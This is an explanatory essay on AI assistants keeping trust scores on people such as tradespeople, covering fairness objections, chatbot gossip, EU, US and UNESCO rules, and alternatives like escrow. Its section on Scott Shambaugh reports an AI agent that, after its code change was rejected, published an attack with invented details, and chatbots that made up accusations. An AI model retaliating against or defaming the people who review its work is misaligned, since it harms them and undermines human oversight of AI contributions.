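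AI assistants could concentrate power without anyone planning it. If most households use assistants built on the same language model, those assistants may all judge a plumber's late arrival the same way. The plumber would then in effect face a single rater, even though each household kept a private record. The objection therefore also applies to private records that all depend on the same judgement.

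### Mistakes that never fade

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) retells a case from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. A man in his mid-thirties had been briefly imprisoned as a juvenile and had written about it for specialist journals at the time. He had kept a clean record since, but anyone who searched his name online could find out about his past, and he lost job opportunities and romantic relationships as a result.

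The argument from such cases is that people who have changed deserve a fresh start, and a permanent record denies them one. It follows that permanent records are unfair, but not that all scores are, because a score can give less weight to older events. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a bad job keeps only 12 per cent of its original weight after 20 more jobs. The web pages about Solove's example had no such formula, and a written note in an assistant's memory that the plumber "took a deposit and vanished" also keeps its full weight until someone deletes it.

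Letting new reports outweigh old ones helps only people who still get hired. A plumber whom nobody hires because of one bad job can't get new reports. Scores that fade with time avoid this problem, but they also help cheats who are willing to wait.

Forgiveness can instead depend on what someone does to put things right. China's 2025 guideline calls this "credit repair". Once someone has completed the process, the authorities must stop publishing the bad record, remove the person from the relevant blacklist and lift the penalties. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025) describes separate repair rules for companies, which took effect in April 2026.

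According to GMT8 Press, Chinese courts added 2.457 million debtors to their blacklist in 2024 and restored the credit of 2.821 million. China Services Info's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* confirms that the list shrank that year for the first time in ten years. These figures show that people can get off an official blacklist, but not whether employers and lenders who saw a name on it forgot it afterwards.

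### No way to see, answer or leave

The last objection is about the scored person's lack of power:

1. People should be able to see and challenge judgements that could seriously harm them, or else take their business elsewhere.
2. People with a reputation score often can't do any of these things.
3. Such scores are therefore unfair, even if most of them are accurate.

Citron and Pasquale propose that regulators test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misclassify them. These safeguards wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to scoring itself, but they would remove much of what makes secret scores frightening.

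Defenders can reply that ordinary gossip fails the same test. The plumber can't read what the neighbours say to each other or appeal against it, and a written score would be much easier to inspect. Full openness also has drawbacks, since cheats can learn to avoid detection and customers may be afraid to complain if the plumber will see who did. Still, a scoring system spreads judgements further and faster than gossip does, so gossip's faults don't excuse it.

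This objection is the hardest to answer for today's assistants. The householder can at least read some of what an assistant has saved about them, but the plumber can't see or correct the notes that customers' assistants keep. The plumber can find other customers if those notes stay private, but may not be able to if the assistants pool them.

### The case for keeping records

People have judged each other by reputation for as long as they have lived in groups. In *The Morality of Gossip*, Fabre accepts that gossip has valuable social functions and argues that it is wrong only when it fails to show people the concern and respect they are owed. By that standard, it can be acceptable to warn others truthfully about a dangerous plumber, but not to mock the plumber's divorce.

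Victims of misconduct have the most to gain from records. Suppose a plumber takes a deposit from an elderly customer and never comes back. The sum may be too small for a lawsuit, so warning other households may be the customer's only useful response. If no assistant may keep or share that warning, the plumber can do the same to the next customer. Reputations can also protect weaker parties against stronger ones, as when plumbers warn each other about a landlord who doesn't pay.

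Strahilevitz (2007), in *Reputation Nation*, adds that good records about individuals replace cruder proxies. Evidence from Airbnb and from employers who stopped asking about criminal records supports this.

Under the beta formula, a prejudice affects a person's score less as their record grows. Suppose an assistant wrongly starts one plumber at 0.7 and another at 0.3 because of their backgrounds, and gives each starting score the weight of ten observed jobs. If each plumber then does 20 good jobs, their scores rise to 0.90 and 0.77, and the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13. After 90 good jobs each, the gap is 0.04.

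This example assumes that the assistant hires both plumbers equally often and judges their work the same way. In practice, it might never hire the second plumber, or might mark them down for faults it overlooks in the first.

### When AI systems gossip about people

Krueger and Osler define gossip as telling someone about an absent third person. The information must go beyond common knowledge, and the speaker usually accuses the absent person of breaking a norm. They argue that chatbots can gossip in this sense without being conscious or having motives.

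Their main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. In early 2023, Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, people sent Roose hostile answers other companies' chatbots had given when asked about him. Google's Gemini criticised his "focus on sensationalism", and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose."

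Krueger and Osler think these judgements spread from one chatbot to another through training data. They call this gossip "feral" because chatbots lack the restraint on human gossips, who lose their listeners' trust if a story becomes too implausible. But the Roose case is weak evidence that judgements spread this way. Roose's article went viral, so several models could have picked up the same hostile associations from public discussion of it. Krueger and Osler say that, as far as they know, no human had made these accusations, but they don't trace any of them from one chatbot to another.

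Gossip between AI agents need not go unchecked either, since agents in RepuNet and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues weighed it before relying on it. But those agents were gossiping about games that had taken place, and chatbots can invent the whole story. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been imprisoned for bribery, and it cited a nonexistent newspaper article that accused the legal scholar Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment.

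Chatbots can harm people even if they don't pass gossip to each other. Krueger and Osler describe a "soft" blacklist, in which an employer asks a chatbot about an applicant, gets a vaguely negative answer and quietly chooses somebody else, and the applicant never learns why. Roose found out only because other people told him, and he could respond in a newspaper.

A trust record could avoid some of these problems by showing who reported an event, when it happened and how much evidence there was. A chatbot's remark about Roose included none of that. The people who worry most about scores might therefore prefer a score with a clear source to a language model's unexplained opinion.

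### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, whom it had actually dealt with. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting program. The project requires a human to be involved in any new code and to understand it, and Shambaugh had closed the agent's request to make a change.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent ignored the context and presented invented details as fact. The post also left out a good reason for the refusal, which was that Shambaugh had set the task aside to help new human programmers learn how to contribute.

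As the story spread, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. His estimate is a rough impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers who saw only the agent's version.

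Shambaugh worried that ChatGPT might repeat the accusation to an employer who asked it to review his job application. Nobody has reported that this happened, but the case shows how an agent can make a private judgement public without anyone checking it first. It also shows why limiting reports to real dealings isn't enough, since the agent had dealt with Shambaugh and was reporting on its own dispute with him.

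A numerical score would have limited the damage from a single report. If a maintainer had 200 good ratings, one bad rating would lower their beta score only from 0.995 to 0.990, whereas a well-written attack may be the first thing a stranger reads. But this protection depends on many honest ratings and few fake ones. Shambaugh points out that one person could run a hundred agents, enough to swamp most people's records.

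The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they hadn't ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The agent's instructions told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but didn't mention attacking anyone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator had directed it, and 5 per cent that a human had written the post while posing as an AI.

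It may not be an isolated case. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, another agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who banned it.

### Do the objections apply to scores on AI agents?

After the attack, Shambaugh asked the software platform GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to keep a public record of what it had done. Few people would see that as unfair to the agent. Most objections to scoring depend on interests that people have and today's software probably lacks, but they can still apply when an agent's score affects the person behind it.

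| Objection | An agent considered alone | The person behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaves its setting | The agent has no private life to expose | Its purchases may reveal a principal's illness or debts |
| A person becomes a prediction | There is no person to wrong | Others may assume that the principal is dishonest too |
| Rating is a form of control | Better behaviour is the aim | A principal may drop a fair complaint to protect the agent's score |
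| Mistakes never fade | Old ratings become misleading when the software changes | A small business may lose work over a fault it has fixed |
| No way to see, answer or leave | Errors mislead buyers but don't wrong the agent | The principal needs to see and challenge the score |

The objections return more strongly when an agent's principal is one person rather than a large company. A large company can hire staff to dispute its sales agent's score, but a plumber who works alone could lose their livelihood if their booking agent gets a bad score. This is probably also why China's plans to rate companies have caused much less alarm than the idea of rating citizens.

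A company's score can still be a poor guide to its conduct. Brussee notes that Alibaba had the highest possible credit score in its home province of Zhejiang despite its monopolistic behaviour.

Sometimes the record should cover the person who runs an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to answer comments without asking first, and left it running for six days after the attack. If the operator's account is true, it would be false to record that they harass people, but accurate to record that they leave an agent unsupervised, and that would help anyone deciding whether to let their next agent in. The operator is still anonymous, so nobody can attach either record to them.

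## Which scores on people does the law forbid?

The strictest law, the European Union's AI Act, forbids AI-based scores that lead to worse treatment in an unrelated part of someone's life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Most records that customers, shops and banks keep on their own dealings are legal, because the Act doesn't forbid scoring itself. The United States has no comparable ban for private companies, but it regulates firms that sell reports about people.

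### What the EU ban covers

The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. Companies outside the EU must obey it too if people inside the EU use what their systems produce.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. On the Commission's reading, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

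1. An AI system evaluates or classifies human beings, individually or in groups.
2. The evaluation covers a certain period of time.
3. It relies on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics, which the system may know, infer or predict.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate.

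The ban covers scores on human beings and generally leaves out scores on companies, so it doesn't stop a bank from rating a plumbing firm's finances. But a company's score may fall under the ban if it combines evaluations of individual people, such as ratings of each employee's behaviour, and directly affects those people.

The score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so an assistant can't avoid the ban by writing "unreliable" instead of 0.33. The ban covers only AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The beta formula only adds and divides, so it probably isn't an AI system by itself, but a language model that reads the plumber's messages and decides which jobs count as good almost certainly is one.

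The ban covers evaluating people over a period of time, so a single rating of one job normally falls outside it. The Commission wants regulators to look at all the circumstances so that nobody can evade the law on a technicality. An assistant that updated a plumber's score after every job and deleted the history each time would probably still be evaluating the plumber over time.

**Behaviour or characteristics.** Social behaviour includes how people pay their debts, use services and obey traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, health, preferences and reliability. The data can come from the person, surveillance, third parties or the system's inferences. Almost any running record of how a plumber works would qualify, so most cases depend on what happens to the plumber as a result.

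Singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if the person suffers no particular harm. Rewards can count too, because giving some people priority for housing leaves others further down the list.

The score must help cause the treatment, but it needn't be the only cause. If a human makes the final decision, the ban can still apply as long as the score played a sufficiently important part. The ban can also apply when one organisation calculates the score and another uses it. It can even apply before anyone has suffered, if the system can produce the forbidden result.

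**Unrelated or disproportionate treatment.** Either one is enough. To decide whether two contexts are related, the Commission considers the purpose of the score, where the data came from and usually what people could reasonably expect. This is close to Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which it also matters whether information has left the setting it belongs to. Treatment is disproportionate if it is too severe for the behaviour, so a score can be illegal even if it never leaves its original setting.

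If regulators investigate, the provider and deployer must show that the practice is legitimate. They must explain how the system works and where its data comes from, show that the data is relevant and lawfully collected, and justify any bad treatment that follows. A company that can't explain how a stored judgement about a person affects its AI assistant's answers would struggle to defend using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

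### Examples on both sides

In one of the European Commission's examples of an illegal system, a municipality scores its residents' trustworthiness. Residents lose points for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day, paying local taxes late or doing too little volunteering. Those with low scores lose public benefits and face closer surveillance. The penalties are far too severe for such minor faults, and the system draws on many parts of people's lives.

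Another example, in which a tax authority profiles parents who receive child benefits, closely follows the Dutch childcare affair. Other examples show that the same kind of business can score people legally or illegally, depending mainly on the data:

| | Illegal | Legal if the treatment is proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Using unrelated bank data to set the price of life insurance | Raising a driver's premium because a device in the car recorded speeding |
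| Loans | Refusing a housing loan because of unrelated personal characteristics | Assessing income, spending and other financial circumstances |
| Fraud checks | Predicting benefit fraud from a spouse's nationality or from social media | Checking a customer's transactions and past conduct for signs of financial fraud |

Plain user ratings, such as the stars that passengers give drivers, are also outside the ban because they only combine human opinions and don't necessarily involve AI. The ban applies if an AI system combines the stars with other information to evaluate the driver and the remaining conditions are met.

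The Commission's examples of legal scoring must also comply with other laws, and the Commission stresses that every case needs its own assessment. It also wants the bans in Article 5 read narrowly, since breaking them brings the highest fines. A court that read them narrowly might reject some of the Commission's broader interpretations, such as its view that rewards can count.

### Who is responsible for a personal assistant?

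The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties. Someone who asks an assistant to find a plumber for their home therefore has no duties under the ban, but the company that supplies the assistant does, because the exemption covers only the user.

The same exemption wouldn't protect the plumber if their booking agent scored customers, because they would be using it for work and would count as a deployer. A private landlord who regularly earns rent would probably count as one too, since the European Commission treats any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional.

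Providers of general-purpose systems have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse. They should build in safeguards, forbid social scoring in their terms of use and tell deployers what the law forbids. But the Commission accepts that a provider may not know how each customer uses a flexible product, and it doesn't expect providers to monitor everything their customers do. Releasing an agent as free, open-source software doesn't exempt it from the ban.

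### Five cases involving agents

The guidelines don't discuss AI agents that keep records on the people they deal with, so the answers below apply the Commission's tests to such agents. Some of these answers are uncertain.

#### An assistant notes that a plumber missed two appointments

An assistant's note that a plumber "missed two appointments" is almost certainly legal. The missed appointments are a fact about the plumber's work, and even if the assistant turned them into the label "unreliable", the householder would probably just hire somebody else. That is a mild response, and it uses the information in the context it came from.

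The answer is less clear if millions of households use the same assistant. Each household may respond reasonably to its own experience, but if the assistants shared notes and all refused to hire anyone who had missed two appointments, a plumber could lose most of their work. A regulator could see that as disproportionate treatment by the company behind the assistants. The company could reply that each household made its own choice. The guidelines don't settle whether the effects of many small decisions should be added together.

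#### A shop's agent gives reliable customers faster refunds

This is legal if everyone else still gets a normal refund. The European Commission gives nearly the same example, in which an online shop offers quicker returns, or refunds without a return, to customers who buy often and send little back. The reward relates to how people have behaved as customers of that shop, and nobody loses the standard service.

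The shop couldn't make the standard service so slow that it became a punishment. EU consumer law gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel most purchases, and a low score doesn't remove that right. The perk would be harder to justify if it depended on a customer's neighbourhood or private messages instead of their past returns.

#### Agents pool ratings from messages and payments, and landlords use them

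Suppose assistants across a town read tradespeople's messages and payment records, combine what they find into a score for each person, and let landlords look it up. A plumber then loses a flat because he often arrived late at work. This scoring is probably illegal because it covers a person's behaviour over time and leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life.

Calling the scores "user ratings" wouldn't help, because AI has interpreted the messages and combined them with other data. Both the company that runs the pool and the landlords who rely on it could be breaking the law.

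It is uncertain which payments are relevant to renting. Unpaid rent plainly is, and a late payment to a parts supplier might be. A tenant score that used only relevant financial records could be legal, and it might not even fall under the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records complaints that those rules don't clearly cover tenant screening, and the Commission plans to keep watching the area.

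#### A marketplace scores a sole trader's agent

It is unclear whether a score on a software agent counts as a score on the person who uses it. Suppose a plumber works alone and uses a booking agent, and a marketplace gives that agent a low score. If the score is based only on the agent's technical errors, it doesn't evaluate a human being. But a sole trader's business isn't legally separate from its owner, as a company is. If the score drops when the plumber arrives late, it is in effect a score on the plumber.

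The exception for company scores that combine evaluations of individuals supports this view. A regulator could reason that a score on a one-person business directly affects that person. Even so, the marketplace would break the ban only if the score led to unrelated or disproportionate treatment. Ranking the plumber lower in a list of plumbers for arriving late would normally be neither unrelated nor disproportionate.

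#### An assistant helps less after "bad" interactions

Whether the law forbids a count of good and bad interactions depends on what "bad" means and what the assistant does with the count. The count in Simon Willison's ChatGPT profile might have been a rating of ChatGPT's own answers rather than of him. If such a count did rate the user, it would probably be a score based on behaviour over time, and giving the user worse help because of it would be unfavourable treatment.

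The behaviour and the treatment would both occur within the same service, so the main question would be whether the treatment was justified. An assistant has a good safety reason to refuse dangerous chemistry questions from someone who has threatened to poison people. The guidelines allow online platforms to profile users for safety if the consequences fit the misconduct. An assistant has no such reason to give a rude user worse tax advice, and doing so could well be illegal.

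It is also unclear whether the ban applies if nobody intended the effect. A developer might put the count in a model's instructions for some other purpose and never check whether it changes the answers. The Commission thinks a system can break the ban if it is capable of producing the forbidden result, so a developer might break the ban without meaning to. A regulator would still need evidence that the count affected the model's answers.

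### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

When FPF reviewed the ban on social scoring in early 2026, no authority had announced any action under it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's March 2026 list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, although all of them should have named one by August 2025.

The starting date for enforcement is confusing because parts of the Act took effect at different times. The penalty rules began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission gives August 2026 as the date for the rules on enforcing the bans. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices.

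The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the social scoring ban, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendments added two bans on sexually explicit AI content, which began to apply in December. Most member states that took part in the Commission's consultation had seen no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience applying it.

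The amendment could have a larger effect on who investigates AI assistants. The Commission had proposed putting its AI Office in charge of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final law gave the office a larger enforcement role.

### Data protection rules for legal scores

A score that the AI Act does not ban may still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to information about identifiable people, including sole traders, whether or not AI is involved. Anyone who keeps a score covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis, must collect data for a specific purpose and must not keep more than that purpose requires.

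Consent is one possible basis, but few plumbers would agree to a bad score. A company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it has a genuine need, that the data is necessary to meet that need, and that the plumber's interests don't outweigh the company's. Warning customers about repeated missed appointments might pass this test. Recording that the plumber was late because a child was ill almost certainly wouldn't, especially since the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

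The GDPR also generally bars private organisations from processing data about criminal offences, including accusations, unless EU or national law authorises it. A shared list of plumbers who "took a deposit and vanished" could therefore be harder to run legally than a list of those who arrive late, although it might protect customers from much worse losses.

#### When a score becomes a decision

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person can normally explain their side, challenge the decision and ask for a human to step in.

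Credit bureaus can no longer avoid this rule simply by saying that they only calculate scores and that banks make the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to see and correct the information SCHUFA held about her. According to FPF, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

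The ruling could apply to pooled reputations. If assistants automatically reject every plumber with a score below 0.5, the company that calculates the scores could count as making the decision, even though it doesn't do the hiring. The effect on the plumber must also be significant. Losing access to most of the customers in town would probably qualify, but losing one small job probably wouldn't.

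#### Seeing and correcting a score

A person can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them and normally get an answer within a month. In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified how much the organisation must explain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested she might not be able to pay.

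The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had produced the result. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome could help. Under the beta formula, for example, a company could tell the plumber that their eight good jobs and two bad ones gave a score of 0.75, and that it would have been 0.83 if one of the bad jobs had counted as good.

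If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The requirement to explain would be hard to meet if an assistant's language model forms an overall impression of someone, because the reasons the model generates may not match what influenced that impression.

People can also have inaccurate data corrected, including the facts behind an opinion. If the householder cancelled one of the two "missed" appointments, the plumber could ask for that entry to be changed. Judgements are harder to correct. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a test were the candidate's personal data, but it didn't allow candidates to correct wrong answers afterwards. Nor could the plumber demand a higher score just because they disagreed with a fair assessment. They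 might still be able to add missing information, or object to the company keeping the score at all.

### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. A householder can keep a paper list of bad plumbers without giving any of them a copy, and the same should be true of a private note in an assistant.

The exemption is narrow. In 2003, the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had published information about her colleagues on a website, because anyone on the internet could read it. In 2014, it refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A householder who sends a note about the plumber to a pool that anyone can search would probably lose the exemption too.

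The company that provides the assistant doesn't share the householder's exemption. The GDPR explicitly continues to apply to organisations that provide the means for personal data processing. The plumber could therefore try asking the company for any notes about them, but it isn't clear how well this would work:

- The company might argue that it only stores the notes on the householder's behalf, so it isn't the one responsible for answering. This argument would be weaker if the company's model decided by itself what to remember, or if the company used the notes for its own purposes.
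- The notes may mix information about the plumber with private information about the householder. The right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the company might have to remove parts of the notes or withhold some of them.
- The company may not know which of thousands of notes about "the plumber" refer to the person who is asking. Searching every user's memory to find out could itself invade people's privacy.

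These problems make private notes hard to inspect. A pooled score that lists each plumber by name would be much easier to find and challenge, but it could also do far more harm.

### Extra rules for work and credit

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives more protection to people who work through platforms that organise the work with automated systems, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give reasons in writing. Workers can ask for a review and should normally get a reply within two weeks. These rules address the problems that Uber's and Ola's drivers had to take to court.

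The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems to process certain data, including workers' private conversations and emotional states. It gives workers a right to take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave. That could help a plumber who has a good reputation on one platform and would otherwise start with none on another.

An assistant that works for one householder isn't a work platform. A marketplace where assistants book plumbers could be one if it organised the plumbers' work and monitored them automatically. A website that only listed plumbers and their ratings probably wouldn't be one.

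The EU's new consumer credit rules require lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information. According to the European Commission, the rules forbid lenders to take that information from social networks or to include specially protected data, such as health records. An assistant's notes on a customer's private life would be a poor basis for a credit check, even if they helped to predict repayment.

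The AI Act also classifies many scores used in hiring, managing workers and deciding on loans as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027. The delay covers AI used in [employment, education and credit assessment], according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the ban on social scoring or the GDPR.

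### The United States

The main American law on reputation scores, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, covers more than credit. It applies to reports about a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life if someone uses them, or expects to use them, to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits, including a rented home.

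Companies that regularly compile such reports for others must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. They must show people their files and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. They must also leave out most negative information after seven years. An employer or landlord who rejects someone because of a report must tell them why and name the company that supplied it.

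Under the law, a report that covers only the reporter's own dealings with someone isn't a consumer report, so a householder can tell a neighbour that the plumber missed two appointments without counting as a credit bureau. But a company that collected such experiences from many households and sold them to landlords as a score could well count as one.

It is less clear whether the law covers a score used only to hire a plumber for one job. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the law, have interpreted "employment" to include work by independent contractors, but some courts have disagreed.

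#### The Eightfold case

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers sort applications. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from many sources and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, so applicants should be able to see them and correct mistakes before an employer rejects them.

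Eightfold denies gathering data from social media and says it uses information that applicants have shared or its customers have provided. The source of the data matters because the law covers companies that assemble or evaluate information to supply reports to others. A company that only sells a tool for employers to analyse their own applications has a stronger case for being exempt than one that adds information from elsewhere.

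The same distinction could decide how the law treats AI assistants. An assistant that uses only its user's dealings with a plumber resembles a private notebook. If its developer combined records from thousands of users and told each of them whom to trust, the applicants' argument against Eightfold would apply much better to the developer.

#### Texas

Texas has a ban that closely resembles the EU's, but it applies only to government. Since January 2026, state and local bodies may not use AI to give people a social score that could lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment, or that could violate someone's constitutional or other legal rights. Unlike the EU ban, the Texas ban doesn't require the evaluation to cover a period of time, but it does require an intention to calculate a social score or something similar.

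Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's law. The law would stop a Texas city from copying the municipality in the Commission's example, but not a private landlord from buying a score based on a plumber's late arrivals. The plumber would have to rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act or on laws against discrimination.

### UNESCO's position

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has made the broadest statement against social scoring. In November 2021, its 193 member states adopted a recommendation that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation makes no exception for private companies or for scores used in only one part of a person's life.

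The recommendation isn't legally binding, and China, one of the countries that adopted it, still runs its blacklists. It also doesn't define social scoring precisely enough to decide a difficult case, and it gives little guidance on whether a customer's assistant may remember two missed appointments.

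## What are the alternatives, and what limits would make a trust record defensible?

For a single purchase, holding back payment often protects a buyer better than scoring the seller. A trust record is easier to justify when the two parties will deal again, when nobody can check the work until much later, or when a bad job could do harm that money can't repair. Even then, the record needs limits on what goes into it, how long it lasts and who can see it.

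Designers should therefore first ask what a score is for. The householder may want to avoid losing money, check that a plumber is qualified, discourage careless work or warn the neighbours. Only warning the neighbours plainly requires a record of what the plumber has done. Some jobs need no protection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a "complexity floor", below which arranging and checking a task takes more effort than the task is worth.

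### Substitutes for a score

Other industries seldom rely on reputation alone. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, point out that builders post bonds that pay the client if a project fails, doctors carry liability insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. AI agents could use similar arrangements:

| Substitute | What it needs | Where it fails |
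|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment | Someone to decide whether the work is done | The harm exceeds the price, or the decision is wrong |
| Deposit that a cheat forfeits | Money to pledge and a fair way to settle disputes | Honest newcomers can't afford it |
| Staged payment | Work that divides into useful parts | An unfinished job is worth little |
| Enforceable contract | Known parties and conduct that others can observe | Enforcement costs more than the claim |
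| Mediation | A third party that everyone trusts to act for them | Too few people use it |
| Proof of the work | A reliable test | Quality is a matter of judgement |
| Credential that proves one fact | An honest and careful issuer | A qualified person does bad work |
| Permission limited to the task | Limits that someone can set in advance | The agent chooses badly within them |

Escrow is enough when the user can lose only the fee, as when an agent makes a set of slides, but not when the agent must control the user's money before anyone can check the result, as in a currency trade. For those jobs, Hua and colleagues propose adding an underwriter, which charges a premium, may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and repays the user if an agreed type of failure occurs. The underwriter still has to estimate how often such agents fail, so insurance may move the scoring from the buyer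 to the insurer rather than eliminate it.

Escrow also gives power to the evaluator who decides whether the work is done. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of security in trade between agents, a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or flood the pool of evaluators with fakes. *TessPay* (2026) proposes releasing the money only on cryptographic evidence that the agent carried out the task, but that would work much better for a data download than for a boiler repair.

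*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing a task until someone can check every part, and adding a dispute process for work that remains hard to judge. The supplier puts up a bond before starting. The work counts as accepted unless the customer challenges it by a deadline and puts up a matching bond. A panel of human experts or AI agents can then decide the dispute. The second bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it might also prevent a customer without much money from making a justified one.

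None of this helps if the agent asks for the wrong thing. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent can have valid permission, pay correctly and buy from an honest merchant, and still leave its user worse off. If the householder's assistant orders a valve in the wrong size, the seller delivers that valve and escrow releases the money. A score on the seller wouldn't prevent the mistake either. The householder needs a right to return the valve, or a chance to approve the order first.

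A deposit can replace a good record, but an agent with a good record needs a smaller deposit. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent that steals loses its deposit and damages its future business. Suppose it could steal 70 cents of each dollar it handles or earn an honest fee of 6 cents. If the agent expects no more business, it takes a deposit of at least 64 cents per dollar to make theft unprofitable. If its present and future fees are worth 60 cents per dollar, a deposit of just over 10 cents is enough. (Both figures ignore the cost of tying up the money.) *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that new agents have no assets to pledge and proposes that agents pledge their reputations instead. That would require reputation scores again, and it wouldn't help an honest newcomer, who has no reputation to pledge.

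Contracts and mediation can work without any history. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, both increased cooperation more than reputation did. In the pump example, where lending costs 1 and borrowing is worth 2, two plumbers could sign a contract under which anyone who refuses a willing lender pays that lender 1.5. Refusing a willing lender would then yield 0.5, while lending in return would yield 1. Alternatively, a mediator could announce that it will lend both pumps if both plumbers let it decide, but that if only one does, it will keep that plumber's pump. Using the mediator then never leaves a plumber worse off than refusing to lend. But somebody must enforce the contract, and the mediator must stick to its announced plan.

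If the householder only wants to know whether the plumber is allowed to work on gas, a credential can settle that without a history of the plumber's jobs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes digital credentials in which an issuer signs a statement, the holder keeps it, and anyone who trusts the issuer can check the signature. The same method could prove that a distinct human stands behind an agent, which would make fake identities harder to create.

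A certificate's reliability then depends on its issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. It cites a 2009 study by Edelman in which sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Limited permissions protect the principal from mistakes as well as from cheats. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. The householder could similarly let the assistant spend $60 on a valve today, so that a bad purchase couldn't empty the bank account.

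### Paying in stages

Suppose the plumber wants $200 in advance, and the householder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a stranger will take the money and disappear. If the householder pays everything at once, the average loss is 0.1 × $200, or $20. If the householder instead pays $50 before each of four stages and stops when a stage isn't done, a cheat can take only $50. The average loss falls to $5, and the householder needs no record of the plumber.

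The $5 figure assumes that one stranger in ten is a cheat. If each stage independently had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and the average loss would be about $17. The householder's maximum loss would still be $50.

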